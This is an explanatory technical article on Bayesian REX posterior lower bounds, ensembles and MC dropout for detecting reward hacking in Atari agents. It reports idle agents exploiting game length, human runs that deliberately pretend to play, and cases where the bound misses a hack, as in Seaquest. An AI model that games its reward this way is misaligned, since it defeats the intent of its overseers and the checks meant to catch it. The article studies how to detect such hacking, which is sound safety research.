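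Brown and Niekum also tested whether the bound holds as often as it should, using 200 random 9-by-9 grids with known true rewards. The 95th-percentile bound exceeded the true loss by an average of 0.94 with one demonstration and 0.13 with nine. It was a valid upper bound in 98% of trials. An older bound by Syed and Schapire, which doesn't use a posterior, was 143 with one demonstration and 48 with nine. No policy can lose more than 10 in these grids, so bounds that large are uninformative. Brown and Niekum calculated that the older method would need 23,146 demonstrations to match what theirs achieved with one.

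The bound became unreliable when the likelihood treated the demonstrator as more reliable than it was. In one test, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. Values between 1 and 10 for the trust parameter (α in the Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning formula given earlier) gave accurate bounds, but at 50 the bound was often lower than the true loss. Earlier studies used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrators. Setting β too high in Bayesian REX carries the same risk.

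### From loss to return

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses the percentile method's bound to decide what to ask a demonstrator, notes that the method works with any distribution over rewards. Brown and colleagues could therefore apply it to a posterior based on rankings. They bound the policy's return from below instead of bounding its loss from above, because computing a loss requires V* for every sampled reward, which PolicyWalk finds anyway but Bayesian REX never computes.

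A lower bound on a policy's return is harder to interpret than an upper bound on its loss. A lower bound of 31.5 on the return doesn't show how close the policy is to optimal, because nobody knows what the best policy would get. A loss of zero means that the policy is optimal. Brown suggests dividing the loss by V*, the best possible return, so that a bound of 5% means the policy probably achieves at least 95% of V*. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses value-at-risk bounds to judge whether a robot has seen enough demonstrations.

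The procedure in Bayesian REX has four steps:

1. Run the policy 100 times, pass every state through the feature network and add up the 64 features over each run.
2. Average the totals over the 100 runs. The result is the policy's feature counts, Φ.
3. Put the sampled weight vectors into a matrix W, one per row, and multiply it by Φ. Each entry of WΦ is the policy's expected return under one sampled reward.
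4. Average the entries to get the mean return. Then sort them and read off the value 5% of the way up from the bottom, which is the 5% lower bound.

The third step uses the same shortcut as the sampler. Because the rewards are linear in the features, the weights come out of the expectation:

$$V^{\pi}_{R}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}w^{\top}\phi(s_t)\Big]=w^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\phi(s_t)\Big]=w^{\top}\Phi_{\pi}$$

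One evaluation of the policy is therefore enough for all the rewards. If every sample were a different neural network, each would have to process every recorded state. A hundred runs of the idle agent in Beam Rider contain about 10 million states, so 9,750 networks would need almost 100 billion passes. With shared features, 10 million passes and 624,000 multiplications are enough. In a small task with |S| states, where researchers evaluate a policy exactly by solving a system of equations, shared features reduce the computation for N rewards and k features from O(N|S|³) to O(|S|³ + Nk).

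All sampled weight vectors have length 1, so no sample can dominate the average or the bottom of the list just by having large weights.

### Two policies in the four-reward example

The four candidate rewards from the previous section show how the mean and the bound can disagree. The first feature was the number of steps survived, in hundreds, and the second was the number of enemies shot. Suppose an idle policy survives 10,000 steps and shoots nothing, so its Φ is (100, 0). An honest policy survives 400 steps and shoots seven enemies, so its Φ is (4, 7).

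| Candidate | Weights | Posterior | Return of idle policy | Return of honest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.384 | 60 | 8.0 |
| b | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.226 | −60 | 3.2 |
| c | (0, 1) | 0.366 | 0 | 7.0 |
| d | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.024 | 80 | −1.0 |
| **Mean return** | | | **11.4** | **6.3** |
| **5% lower bound** | | | **−60** | **3.2** |

The idle policy has the highest mean return, so an agent trained on the average reward would learn to stay idle if these were its only options. Ranking by the lower bound reverses the order. Candidate b penalises survival and gives the idle policy a return of −60. Its probability is 22.6%, well above 5%, so −60 becomes the idle policy's bound. The honest policy does worst under candidate d, but d has a probability of only 2.4%, so the 5th percentile is the next lowest return, 3.2.

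A percentile can also change abruptly. If new rankings reduced the probability of b to 4%, the idle policy's bound would jump from −60 to 0, although b would still give it −60. CVaR, the average over the worst tail, would change more gradually.

### The idle agent in Beam Rider

Brown and colleagues first applied the test to the four Beam Rider policies described earlier, A to D, whose scores and game lengths rise together. These were checkpoints of a single agent trained on the true game score, saved after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 updates. Mean return and the lower bound both rose with the true score, even for C and D, which scored higher than the best demonstration (1,332). The test was fairly easy because the demonstrations also came from checkpoints of an agent trained on the game score, so the four policies probably played in a style similar to the demonstrations.

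Since longer games went with higher scores, the learned rewards might simply pay a little for every step. To find out, the researchers tested a no-op policy, which never acts. After the player's ship has been hit, Beam Rider waits for a movement before sending more enemies, so the idle agent survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps. The last two columns divide each result by the average length of the game:

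| Policy | Mean return | 5% lower bound | True score | Steps | Mean per step | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 | 1,413 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 | 2,390 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| No-op | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 | 0.001 | −0.016 |

The idle agent has the highest mean return and by far the lowest bound. Someone choosing by mean return alone would pick an agent that never scores.

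Both results follow from the reward per step and the length of the game. On average, the sampled rewards assign about 0.001 to an idle step, a nineteenth of what they assign to a step by policy D, but the idle game lasts 34 times as long, so its average total is higher. At the 5th percentile, an idle step gets about −0.016, which adds up to −1,557 over 100,000 steps.

Game length also accounts for most of the gap between the mean and the bound. The gap is 26 for policy D and 1,660 for the idle agent, 64 times as large, but per step the idle agent's gap is only about 1.9 times as large as D's. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) shows that, for linear rewards learned from preferences, an error in the weights can change a policy's value by at most the size of the error times B/(1 − γ), where B limits the size of the feature vector in any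 one step. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100. The Atari calculation does not discount later rewards, so the number of steps, almost 100,000 for the idle agent, takes the place of this factor.

Discounting would therefore have changed the result. If each policy's rewards were spread evenly over the game, a γ of 0.99 would make the idle agent look worse than policy D even on the mean. The idle agent would have a mean of about 0.1 and a bound of about −1.6, compared with 1.9 and 1.1 for D.

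The warning may come from only a minority of the samples. The bound shows that at least 5% of them give the idle agent −1,557 or less. Since the overall mean is 102.5, the remaining 95% must average at least 190. Most of the posterior probability may therefore lie on rewards that favour idling, and the test works because the rankings left enough probability on rewards that punish it. Brown and colleagues also designed this hack themselves after guessing the weakness, so the result is good evidence that the bound can expose a known type of hack, but weaker evidence that it would expose one nobody had thought of.

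### Human players who only pretend to play

Brown and colleagues also had one author play Beam Rider and Enduro well, badly and in deliberately misleading ways. They evaluated one run of each kind. Each Beam Rider run had 1,000 steps and each Enduro run had 3,325, so differences in length could not affect the results.

| Game | Behaviour | Mean return | 5% lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
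| Beam Rider | Plays well | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
| Beam Rider | Tries to play, but badly | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Beam Rider | Moves and shoots, but tries to miss | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Beam Rider | Seeks enemy bullets, never shoots enemies | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Enduro | Plays well | 246.7 | −113.2 | 177 |
| Enduro | Passes cars, then lets them pass | 230.0 | −130.4 | 44 |
| Enduro | Stays beside the last car | 190.8 | −160.6 | 0 |
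| Enduro | Drives fast and rams other cars | 148.4 | −214.3 | 0 |

The mean and the bound both rank the behaviours in a sensible order. The Beam Rider player who tried to miss is the most informative case because this run looks much like real play. Its lower rank suggests that the learned rewards respond to hitting enemies and not just to moving and firing. However, the behaviours differ much less in predicted return than in score. The player who sought enemy bullets scored nothing but still received more than half the good player's mean return, so much of the predicted return in Beam Rider doesn't depend on scoring points.

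The human runs mainly support using the posterior mean, and provide little evidence for using a lower bound as well. The gap between the mean and the bound is between 5.8 and 6.6 for all four behaviours in Beam Rider, and between 351 and 363 in Enduro. Subtracting almost the same amount from every mean does not change their order. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning* (2026), which studies rules for choosing between two treatments, shows formally that allowing for reward uncertainty changes the ranking of policies only if the penalty differs between them. Among the Beam Rider results here, that happens only with the no-op policy.

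### What the bound guarantees

The 5% lower bound b is a *credible* bound, which means that 95% of the posterior probability lies on rewards under which the policy's expected return is at least b. If someone repeatedly drew a true reward from the prior, generated labels with the Bradley-Terry model and computed the bound exactly, the bound would hold 95% of the time. For a particular true reward it may hold less often, and if the prior or the likelihood is wrong, the average rate may also differ from 95%.

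Brown and colleagues state that their bounds are safe only if pre-training has produced good features, the sampler mixes quickly and the rankings are accurate. The first condition is probably the hardest to check. If two behaviours have the same values for all 64 features, they get the same return under every sampled reward, however different they are. A harmful behaviour that the features miss therefore does not increase the spread of returns, and the bound does not reflect the harm. Brown writes that there are very few proposed methods for recognising when features are inadequate. He adds that the uncertainty concerns the agent's own beliefs, so a policy with a good bound may not match what a person would consider safe.

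A stronger guarantee requires information that ranked demonstrations don't provide. *PAC-Bayesian Reward-Certified Outcome Weighted Learning*, for example, assumes a known limit U on how far the observed reward can exceed the true reward in each case. Subtracting U from the observed reward then gives a lower bound on the policy's true value.

The Atari experiments cannot show whether the bound holds 95% of the time. Policy D's bound of 31.5 is in units of the learned reward, while its score of 2,587 is in game points, and there is no fixed conversion between the two. The experiments can only test whether the bounds rank policies correctly. The best evidence on how often such bounds hold comes from the small grids, where they held 98% of the time, but there Brown and Niekum knew the true reward and supplied the correct features.

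### Error from using a limited number of samples

The reported bound is also an estimate of the posterior's 5th percentile, so Brown and Niekum allowed for sampling error by choosing a loss further into the tail. On their grids, the sampler kept about 495 rewards. The 95th percentile of the losses would be the 471st smallest, but they used the 478th to be 95% confident of not underestimating it. This 95% confidence concerns only the sampling error and is separate from the choice of the 95th percentile.

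Bayesian REX leaves out this correction and takes the 5th percentile of its samples directly. With 9,750 independent samples, the correction would be small, moving the bound from the 488th lowest return to roughly the 452nd. With 100, it would move the bound from the fifth lowest to the second lowest. With fewer than 59, even the lowest return would not give a bound with 95% confidence. Neighbouring samples in the Atari chains are strongly correlated, so the effective number may be much smaller than 9,750.

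Estimating the feature counts Φ from an average over 100 games adds a separate error. Only more games can reduce it, because the same estimate of Φ multiplies every sampled weight vector, however many are drawn. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning (2026)* handles a similar combination of limited tasks and limited runs per task by first replacing the average result on each task with a lower bound that accounts for the number of runs. A similar correction in Bayesian REX would lower the return under each sampled reward before taking the percentile. It would matter most for policies whose games vary a lot, and hardly at all for an idle agent.

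### Comparing the bound with known policies

A bound means little without others to compare it with. The Enduro player who played well has a bound of −113.2, so a negative bound isn't by itself a sign of reward hacking. Zero has no special meaning on this scale, and the size of a bound depends on the features the network learned. Bounds from different games or pre-training runs therefore aren't comparable.

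One can calculate bounds for several policies from the same samples, including some policies whose quality is known. In Beam Rider, the idle agent has a higher mean than D, the strongest trained agent, but a far lower bound than A, the weakest. A low bound would suggest an ordinary bad policy if the mean is also low. If the mean is very high, it suggests that the policy behaves in a way that the sampled rewards score very differently, and someone should watch it play before using it.

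The known policies should be as similar as possible to the one being tested. In Enduro, a barely trained agent that scored 7 had a bound of 48.2, and an agent that never acted had a bound of −31.7. Both are higher than the −113.2 of the human who scored 177, although all three games were about the same length. If these results come from the same posterior samples, the bound ranks human runs correctly against each other but not against a trained agent's runs.

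It can also help to evaluate the difference between two policies, by multiplying each sampled weight vector by the difference between their feature counts. Any uncertainty that affects both policies equally then cancels out. In the four-reward example, the honest policy is better than the idle one under candidates b and c, which together have a probability of 59%. The honest policy is the cautious choice because its lower bound is much higher, but the rankings are far from proving that it is better. A suspicious bound also doesn't prove that a policy is hacking the reward. In Breakout, a policy that played very well had a far lower bound than an idle one, and in Seaquest an idle agent had the highest bound of all.

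## Using an ensemble or dropout in place of the posterior

Sampling every weight of a neural network is much harder than sampling the 64 weights in Bayesian REX, so researchers often use one of two approximations that take less compute. They either train several reward networks and compare them, or train one network and switch off random parts of it when it makes predictions. Brown and colleagues tested both on the same five Atari games.

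### Training several networks

A reward ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately on the same task. Each starts from different random weights and is often trained on a different random sample of the data, called a *bootstrap*. Where data are plentiful, training pushes the networks toward similar predictions. Elsewhere they extrapolate differently, and their disagreement stands in for the spread of the posterior. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the most common way to measure uncertainty in reward models trained on human feedback. To save computation, some researchers train only small output layers on top of one shared network, which resembles what Bayesian REX does with its 64 weights.

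An ensemble can match the posterior exactly for a linear model with Gaussian noise, a case considered by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The members are exact samples from the posterior if each trains on data with fresh noise added and training pulls its weights towards a random draw from the prior. An ordinary ensemble leaves out the draw from the prior, so all its uncertainty comes from the data. If every reward in the data is zero, for example, all the members may learn to predict zero everywhere. Osband and colleagues suggest adding to each member a second, random network that training cannot change, so that the members still fit the data but are more likely to disagree elsewhere.

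Ensembles are also small, so they can miss the rewards that would expose a hack. If those rewards have 5% of the posterior probability, five independent draws from the posterior will include at least one of them only 23% of the time. In the four-reward example, candidate b exposes the idle policy and has a probability of 22.6%, but five draws would still miss it 28% of the time.

### Dropout and Osband's objection

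Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each step, which stops the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that it could also approximate Bayesian inference. *Monte Carlo dropout* leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network many times, using different random *masks* to select which activations to set to zero. The spread of the outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. This method requires training only one network.

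Ian Osband objected in 2016 that this spread does not shrink as data accumulate, although a posterior's should. He and colleagues later proved a version of the claim. Dropout training minimises an average loss, and copying every data point leaves the average unchanged, so the network ends up with the same weights and the same spread whether it sees the data once or a thousand times. In the four-reward example, by contrast, counting every label twice reduces the posterior probability of candidate b from 22.6% to 15.3%, and that of d from 2.4% to 0.2%.

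Osband and colleagues call their proof "somewhat contrived", and exact copies of a label arguably shouldn't count as new evidence. But the problem isn't limited to copies. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread for a single layer of K weights trained to predict values whose average is ȳ. If q is the share of weights switched off, the variance of the output is

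$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{K\,q(1-q)\,\bar{y}^{2}}{(K-Kq+q)^{2}}$$

The formula doesn't include the number of data points or how much they vary. In a test with 500 weights and q = 0.5, it predicted a variance of 0.199. The measured variance was 0.214, and it rose only to 0.249 when the standard deviation of the data was ten times as large. The formula does include ȳ, so larger predictions look more uncertain simply because they are larger. Verdoja and Kyrki found that this effect is especially visible when dropout comes just before the last layer.

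The spread should also grow with distance from the data, since a hack usually takes the agent to states absent from the demonstrations. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, fitted simple curves to data with a gap in the middle. The uncertainty from two Bayesian methods grew inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the spread from dropout stayed nearly constant. Combining dropout networks trained from different seeds restored much of the expected pattern, but this requires training an ensemble.

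### The test on five Atari games

The ensemble in the Bayesian REX appendix consists of five T-REX networks with different seeds and different random snippets. All five learn from the same 12 ranked recordings, so their disagreement can't show how much the reward depends on any one recording.

For the dropout test, Brown and colleagues trained one network on complete runs, without the self-supervised tasks, and used a dropout rate of 0.5 on the last layer. They then drew 50 masks and kept each one fixed for every frame of a run, so that it acted as a single reward function. Drawing masks this way is the closest dropout equivalent of sampling the weights w.

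They ran each policy for 100 games. The table compares D, the strongest of the four checkpoints in most games, with the no-op policy. Each cell gives the mean return, then the 5% lower bound. The ensemble's numbers are relative to policy A, the weakest checkpoint, whose mean is set to zero.

| Game | Ensemble, D | Ensemble, no-op | Dropout, D | Dropout, no-op |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 282 / −304 | −1,000 / −5,644 | 63.5 / 11.0 | 171 / −3,386 |
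| Breakout | −58 / −2,140 | −39,338 / −95,987 | 56.0 / 28.5 | 6,051 / 3,912 |
| Enduro | 1,081 / 270 | −1,618 / −3,876 | 663 / 422 | 1,084 / 850 |
| Seaquest | −386 / −837 | −19,818 / −28,210 | 280 / 214 | 16,211 / 10,479 |
| Space Invaders | 443 / 9 | −212 / −312 | 28.9 / 15.6 | 8.4 / −8.6 |

By mean return, the ensemble ranks the no-op policy last in every game, including Seaquest, where the Bayesian posterior gave it the best result. But the ensemble's bounds rank ordinary policies poorly. In Beam Rider, policy D has a bound of −304.0, while the much weaker policy A has −119.5. In Space Invaders, the two policies trained with Bayesian REX score 1,144 and 928 points, yet their bounds, −392 and −387, are below that of the no-op policy.

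Dropout gives the no-op policy the lowest bound in Beam Rider and Space Invaders. In Breakout and Seaquest, the no-op policy's bound is far higher than that of any policy that plays the game. In Enduro, only the policy trained on the Bayesian mean reward has a higher bound than the no-op policy.

### Penalising time instead of idleness

Part of the ensemble's success comes from penalising long games. In Breakout, the policy trained on the Bayesian mean reward scores 389 points over an average of 13,762 steps, and the ensemble gives it −5,390, or −0.40 for each step beyond the length of policy A's games. The MAP policy, which scores 401 points, gets −0.37 per extra step, and the idle agent gets −0.39. The ensemble therefore penalises high-scoring play and idling at about the same rate, and the idle agent comes last because its games are the longest.

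In Breakout, the dropout network's total reward also depended mostly on how long a run lasted, but its reward per step was positive, while the ensemble's was negative. It gave 0.060 per step to the policy that scores 389 and 0.061 to the idle agent. The training data probably explain the difference in sign. The ensemble trained on snippets of equal length, which don't show whether an extra step should add or subtract reward. The dropout network trained on complete runs, in which the better players usually lasted longer.

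In Seaquest, the ensemble gives a higher mean to policy A, which scores 321, than to B, C and D, which score between 827 and 884 in games twice as long. A penalty on long games would explain both this mistake and the idle agent's low rank. The results in Enduro and Space Invaders are better evidence for the ensemble, because the idle agent's games there are about as long as policy A's or slightly shorter, so a penalty on length can't explain the idle agent's rank.

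The comparison with Bayesian REX is also uneven in Breakout. The idle run lasts 7,000 steps in the Bayesian test and 99,994 in the other two, so any error in the reward per step adds up to about 14 times as much in those two.

### What the dropout masks vary

The idle agent's dropout bound is 65% of its mean in both Breakout and Seaquest, but in Beam Rider it is far below zero. The arithmetic of the last layer suggests why. Let c_k be the amount that feature k contributes to a policy's return, that is, its weight times its feature count. With a dropout rate of 0.5 and the usual rescaling, and ignoring any constant term, the return has

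$$\text{mean}=\sum_k c_k,\qquad \text{standard deviation}=\sqrt{\sum_k c_k^{2}}$$

If most contributions are positive and similar in size, the standard deviation is a modest fraction of the mean, however large the mean is. Twenty-two equal contributions would produce a bound of about 65% of the mean. A long idle game then multiplies the mean and the bound by the same factor, so the bound gives no additional warning.

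If large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the return varies widely across masks. For example, contributions of 1,000 and −880 total 120, but a mask that removes only the first leaves a negative return. Something like this probably happened with the idle agent in Beam Rider. The variation therefore measures how much one fitted reward depends on individual features. This may agree with how many other rewards would fit the rankings, but the method doesn't ensure that it does.

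### Luck in the game, mixed into the bounds

Bayesian REX averages the feature counts across games before scoring, which keeps most of the luck in individual games out of the bound. For the ensemble and dropout, Brown and colleagues instead describe scoring each game separately and forming a distribution from the scores.

The results for policy A confirm that the ensemble's bounds include luck. Each network's average return for A is set to zero, so a bound computed from the five averages would also be zero. The actual bounds are −119.5 in Beam Rider and −506.3 in Breakout, and only differences between games can produce these values. The low bound for policy D in Beam Rider may therefore be partly due to greater variation in D's games, and the test is unfair to the ensemble. Averaging each network's returns over the games before computing the bound would fix this. *UBP2* (2026) notes a related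 problem, that plain ensemble disagreement mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and uses a measure that separates them for its reward model.

Pooling also changes what the 5th percentile means. Scoring 100 games with each of five networks gives 500 returns, and the 5th percentile is about the 25th lowest. If one network gives a policy much lower returns than the others do, its 100 returns are the lowest 100 in the pool, and the bound is the lower quartile of that network's returns.

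For an idle agent, whose games hardly vary, the bound is then close to the lowest network's average. In Beam Rider that average is about −5,644, while the mean over all five networks is −1,000, so the other four must average about +161, which is better than policy A. The ensemble ranked the idle agent last in Beam Rider because of one strongly negative network.

The appendix's Breakout bounds for the two policies trained with Bayesian REX look wrong because they are above the means. One policy has a bound of −867.4 and a mean of −5,389.5, and the other has a bound of −1,066.5 and a mean of −3,168.5. This is possible, but the worst 5% of the first policy's returns would have to average below −91,000, nearly as bad as a full idle game. A mistake in the bounds is more likely, since both means fit the pattern of roughly −0.4 per extra step.

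### A shared zero point and scale

A minimum or a low percentile compares numbers from different networks directly, so the numbers have to be in the same units. The Bradley-Terry model doesn't ensure this. Suppose two networks evaluate an honest policy and an idle one:

| | Honest policy | Idle policy |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 10 | 4 |
| Network 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 |
| Network 2, plus 10 | 12 | 15 |
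| New minimum | 10 | 4 |

Adding 10 to both of network 2's returns does not change the difference between them, but it reverses the choice based on the minimum.

The usual fix is to subtract each network's return for a reference policy. If the reference gets 6 from network 1 and 3 from network 2, the honest policy's relative returns are 4 and −1, and the idle policy's are −2 and 2, so the honest policy has the better minimum. But if network 2's outputs were ten times as large, the honest policy's minimum would be −10, which is worse than the idle policy's −2. T-REX networks can easily differ in scale, because nothing determines the size of their outputs.

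Brown and colleagues subtracted each network's average return for policy A but did not adjust the scale. Subtracting one total per network also leaves any constant reward per step in place, which matters when a policy's games are much longer than A's. For the idle agent in Beam Rider, an extra reward of 0.02 per step would raise the mean return from −1,000 to nearly +1,000.

Mismatched units are less of a problem for Bayesian REX because all its samples use the same features, have weight vectors of length 1 and have no constant term. Dropout masks share the weights of one network, which also gives them common units. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) assume in their theory that every candidate reward gives each run a return between zero and a common maximum. In practice, they train the ensemble on bootstrap samples and use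 the largest disagreement between any two members as the uncertainty.

### Policies trained on the substitutes

Brown and colleagues also trained agents on the rewards from each method and measured their true scores:

| Game | Bayesian REX, mean | T-REX ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 5,505 | 5,925 | 7,243 |
| Breakout | 391 | 254 | 53 |
| Enduro | 488 | 282 | 112 |
| Seaquest | 735 | 0 | 0 |
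| Space Invaders | 1,119 | 1,165 | 388 |

The ensemble did about as well as Bayesian REX in two games and much worse in the others. Dropout had the best score in Beam Rider but did badly in the other games, and in Space Invaders it scored below the best demonstration's 600. In Seaquest, the ensemble and dropout both scored zero, although a single T-REX network scored 747.

The evaluations suggest different causes for the two zeros. The dropout reward gives an idle step in Seaquest 0.16 and a step by policy D only 0.12, so an agent earns more per step by waiting than by playing as D does. The ensemble reward seems to penalise time, which would give an agent a reason to end the game quickly. Brown and colleagues don't describe what either agent did, so both explanations are guesses. If the explanation for the ensemble is right, the time penalty that exposed the idle agent also spoiled training.

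Averaging an ensemble does not by itself improve the reward. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared averages of 5 and 20 reward networks that differed only in their initial weights. Neither average improved how the reward assigned credit to individual steps.

### Ensembles and dropout for choosing questions

Later work has tested the two approximations in *offline* preference learning, where the program learns from a fixed collection of recordings without trying anything out. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured uncertainty with either an ensemble of seven networks or 30 dropout masks, and selected the pairs of snippets on which the predictions disagreed most for a person to compare next. They then trained a policy on the resulting reward and scored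 it on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and training on the true reward gets 100.

With the paper's main training algorithm, choosing questions with the ensemble led to a better policy than choosing them with dropout on 13 of 16 datasets, and beat random choice on 14. Dropout did worse than random choice on 11. In a medium-sized maze, for example, the scores were 86.4 for the ensemble, 71.6 for random choice and 52.6 for dropout. Each score averages only three training runs, so small differences mean little.

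The ranking was less clear with a different training algorithm, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL). Shin and colleagues conclude that dropout did better than ensembles with CQL, but the results vary widely. Dropout scored 102.3 and the ensemble 54.8 in the smaller maze, but in the medium maze dropout scored 1.6 and the ensemble 33.1. Choosing questions by expected information gain instead of disagreement raised the ensemble's score in the medium maze to 115.4.

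Accuracy on unseen pairs would not have revealed most of these differences. In the medium maze, the dropout reward ordered 79.5% of unseen pairs correctly and the ensemble reward 78.3%, yet the main algorithm produced a much better policy with the ensemble. When six people supplied the labels for that maze, the ensemble beat dropout with each person's labels, but choosing questions at random did slightly better than both on average.

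Choosing questions only requires uncertainty estimates that rank pairs correctly, but a safety bound also depends on how large the estimates are. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout compressed its uncertainty scores into a narrow range, which might be good enough for comparing pairs but is less suited to judging absolute uncertainty. Since dropout often failed to beat random selection at choosing questions, there is little reason to trust it for a safety bound, which is a harder task.

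### Choosing among the three

For ranked demonstrations and a reward that is plausibly linear in learned features, sampling the last layer is the best default. It takes minutes, provides enough samples to estimate a 5th percentile and puts all the rewards in comparable units. Its main weakness is that every sample shares the same features. To check whether this matters, one can pre-train the features several times with different seeds, run the sampler on each version and see whether the verdict on a policy changes.

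An ensemble makes more sense when fixed features are too restrictive or the reward model is too large to sample. The members should train on different sets of demonstrations, not just different snippets, and some comparisons should be between runs of different lengths so that the labels provide evidence about the value of time. Before comparing members, one should average each member's returns over many games, subtract its return for a reference policy and divide by the spread of its returns on equal-length snippets. With five members, reporting all five results is better than reporting a 5% bound. Evaluating the policies again over the same number of steps shows whether the verdict depends on game length. Even then, agreement between members can be misleading, especially if they are language models that share a pretraining run and so may make the same mistakes.

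Dropout is reasonable as a quick check when a second network would take too much compute. A very low bound, like the one in Beam Rider, is a good reason to watch the policy play. A high bound should not be treated as evidence that a policy is good, because in Breakout and Seaquest dropout gave its highest bounds to an agent that did nothing.

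## Missed hacks and false alarms

The idle agent in Beam Rider combined a high mean return with a very low bound. Brown and colleagues ran the same test on a no-op policy in four other Atari games, and none showed this pattern clearly. The table compares the no-op policy, which scores 0 in every game, with A and D, the weakest and strongest of the four checkpoints trained on the game score. Each policy's cell gives its mean return and then its 5% lower bound. The last column shows the length of the no-op policy's game divided by the length of D's.

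| Game | Policy A | Policy D | No-op | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 17.1 / 7.9 | 57.6 / 31.5 | 102.5 / −1,557.1 | 34 |
| Breakout | 1.5 / 0.5 | 13.9 / 6.2 | 41.2 / 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Enduro | 324.7 / 48.2 | 526.2 / 192.9 | 245.9 / −31.7 | 0.85 |
| Seaquest | 24.3 / 10.8 | 55.8 / 25.3 | 2,471.6 / 842.5 | 44 |
| Space Invaders | 45.1 / 20.6 | 150.5 / 63.8 | 18.8 / 3.8 | 0.59 |

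In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean return alone is enough to detect the no-op policy. The researchers tested seven policies in each game, including two trained with Bayesian REX. The mean and the bound each ranked all seven correctly, so the bound added nothing to what the mean already showed.

The bound helps a little in Breakout. The no-op policy, which never releases the ball, has a higher mean return than D. The no-op policy's bound of 1.0 is lower than those of B, C and D but still higher than A's, even though A scores 1.9 points on average. In Seaquest, the no-op policy has both the highest mean return and the highest bound.

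Across the five games, the bound fully corrected one wrong verdict and partly corrected another. The appendix captions for Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders describe the no-op policy as having a high mean and a low bound, but the numbers don't match that description in any of the three. The no-op policy's mean is high only in the games where it outlasts D.

### The missed hack in Seaquest

In Seaquest, the bound for the no-op policy, which does nothing, is 33 times D's. At least 95% of the sampled rewards assign the no-op policy a return of 842.5 or more. For one of those samples to rank D higher, it would have to assign D at least 15 times D's mean return, so almost all of the posterior must rank the no-op policy above D.

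Game length explains the result. The mean reward per step is 0.025 for both policies, but the idle game lasts 44 times as long. At the 5th percentile, an idle step in Seaquest gets about +0.008, so a long game raises the bound, whereas in Beam Rider that number was negative and a long game lowered the bound a lot.

The rankings gave the sampler little evidence for penalising idling, because all 12 demonstrations came from agents that were playing, so there was no long idle game ranked last. The prior may have made this worse, because it favours rewards that encourage survival.

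### Errors that every sample shares

All the samples use the same features, rankings, prior and preference model. A mistake in any of these can shift every sample in the same direction. Let w* be the true weights, b the error common to all samples, and e_i whatever is left over in sample i. The return of a policy under sample i is then

$$w_i^{\top}\Phi \;=\; \underbrace{w^{*\top}\Phi}_{\text{true return}}+\underbrace{b^{\top}\Phi}_{\text{shared error}}+\underbrace{e_i^{\top}\Phi}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

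Only the last term differs between samples, so the shared error doesn't widen the spread at all.

The idle and honest policies from the four-reward example, with feature counts of (100, 0) and (4, 7) for survival and enemies, show how much this can matter. Suppose that only enemies truly count, at one point each, but the samples wrongly give each hundred steps a weight of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. (The example ignores the fixed length of the weight vectors.)

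| Policy | True return | Mean return | 5% lower bound | Bound with a tenth of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 50 | 33.6 | 48.4 |
| Honest | 7 | 9 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

The idle policy scores much better on the bound. With a hundred times as many rankings of the same kind, the spread would typically shrink but the error would remain, making the wrong answer look more certain (last column).

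This is a general property of Bayesian inference with a wrong model. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that the posterior then settles on the parameters whose predictions are closest to the data, and that its intervals contain the right value less often than they should. More data generally does not help. A common remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which widens the posterior. In the example, a power of one quarter would roughly double the spread and lower the idle policy's bound to 17.1, which is still above the honest policy's 7.7 because widening the posterior does not move its centre.

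Assumptions about the people who supply the data can also be wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers a person who can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits. A robot that overlooks this will infer from the person's choice that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot that is wrong about which options the person had will update strongly toward the opposite of the true reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the learned reward. In its experiments, however, the learned reward consistently improved as the human model became more accurate.

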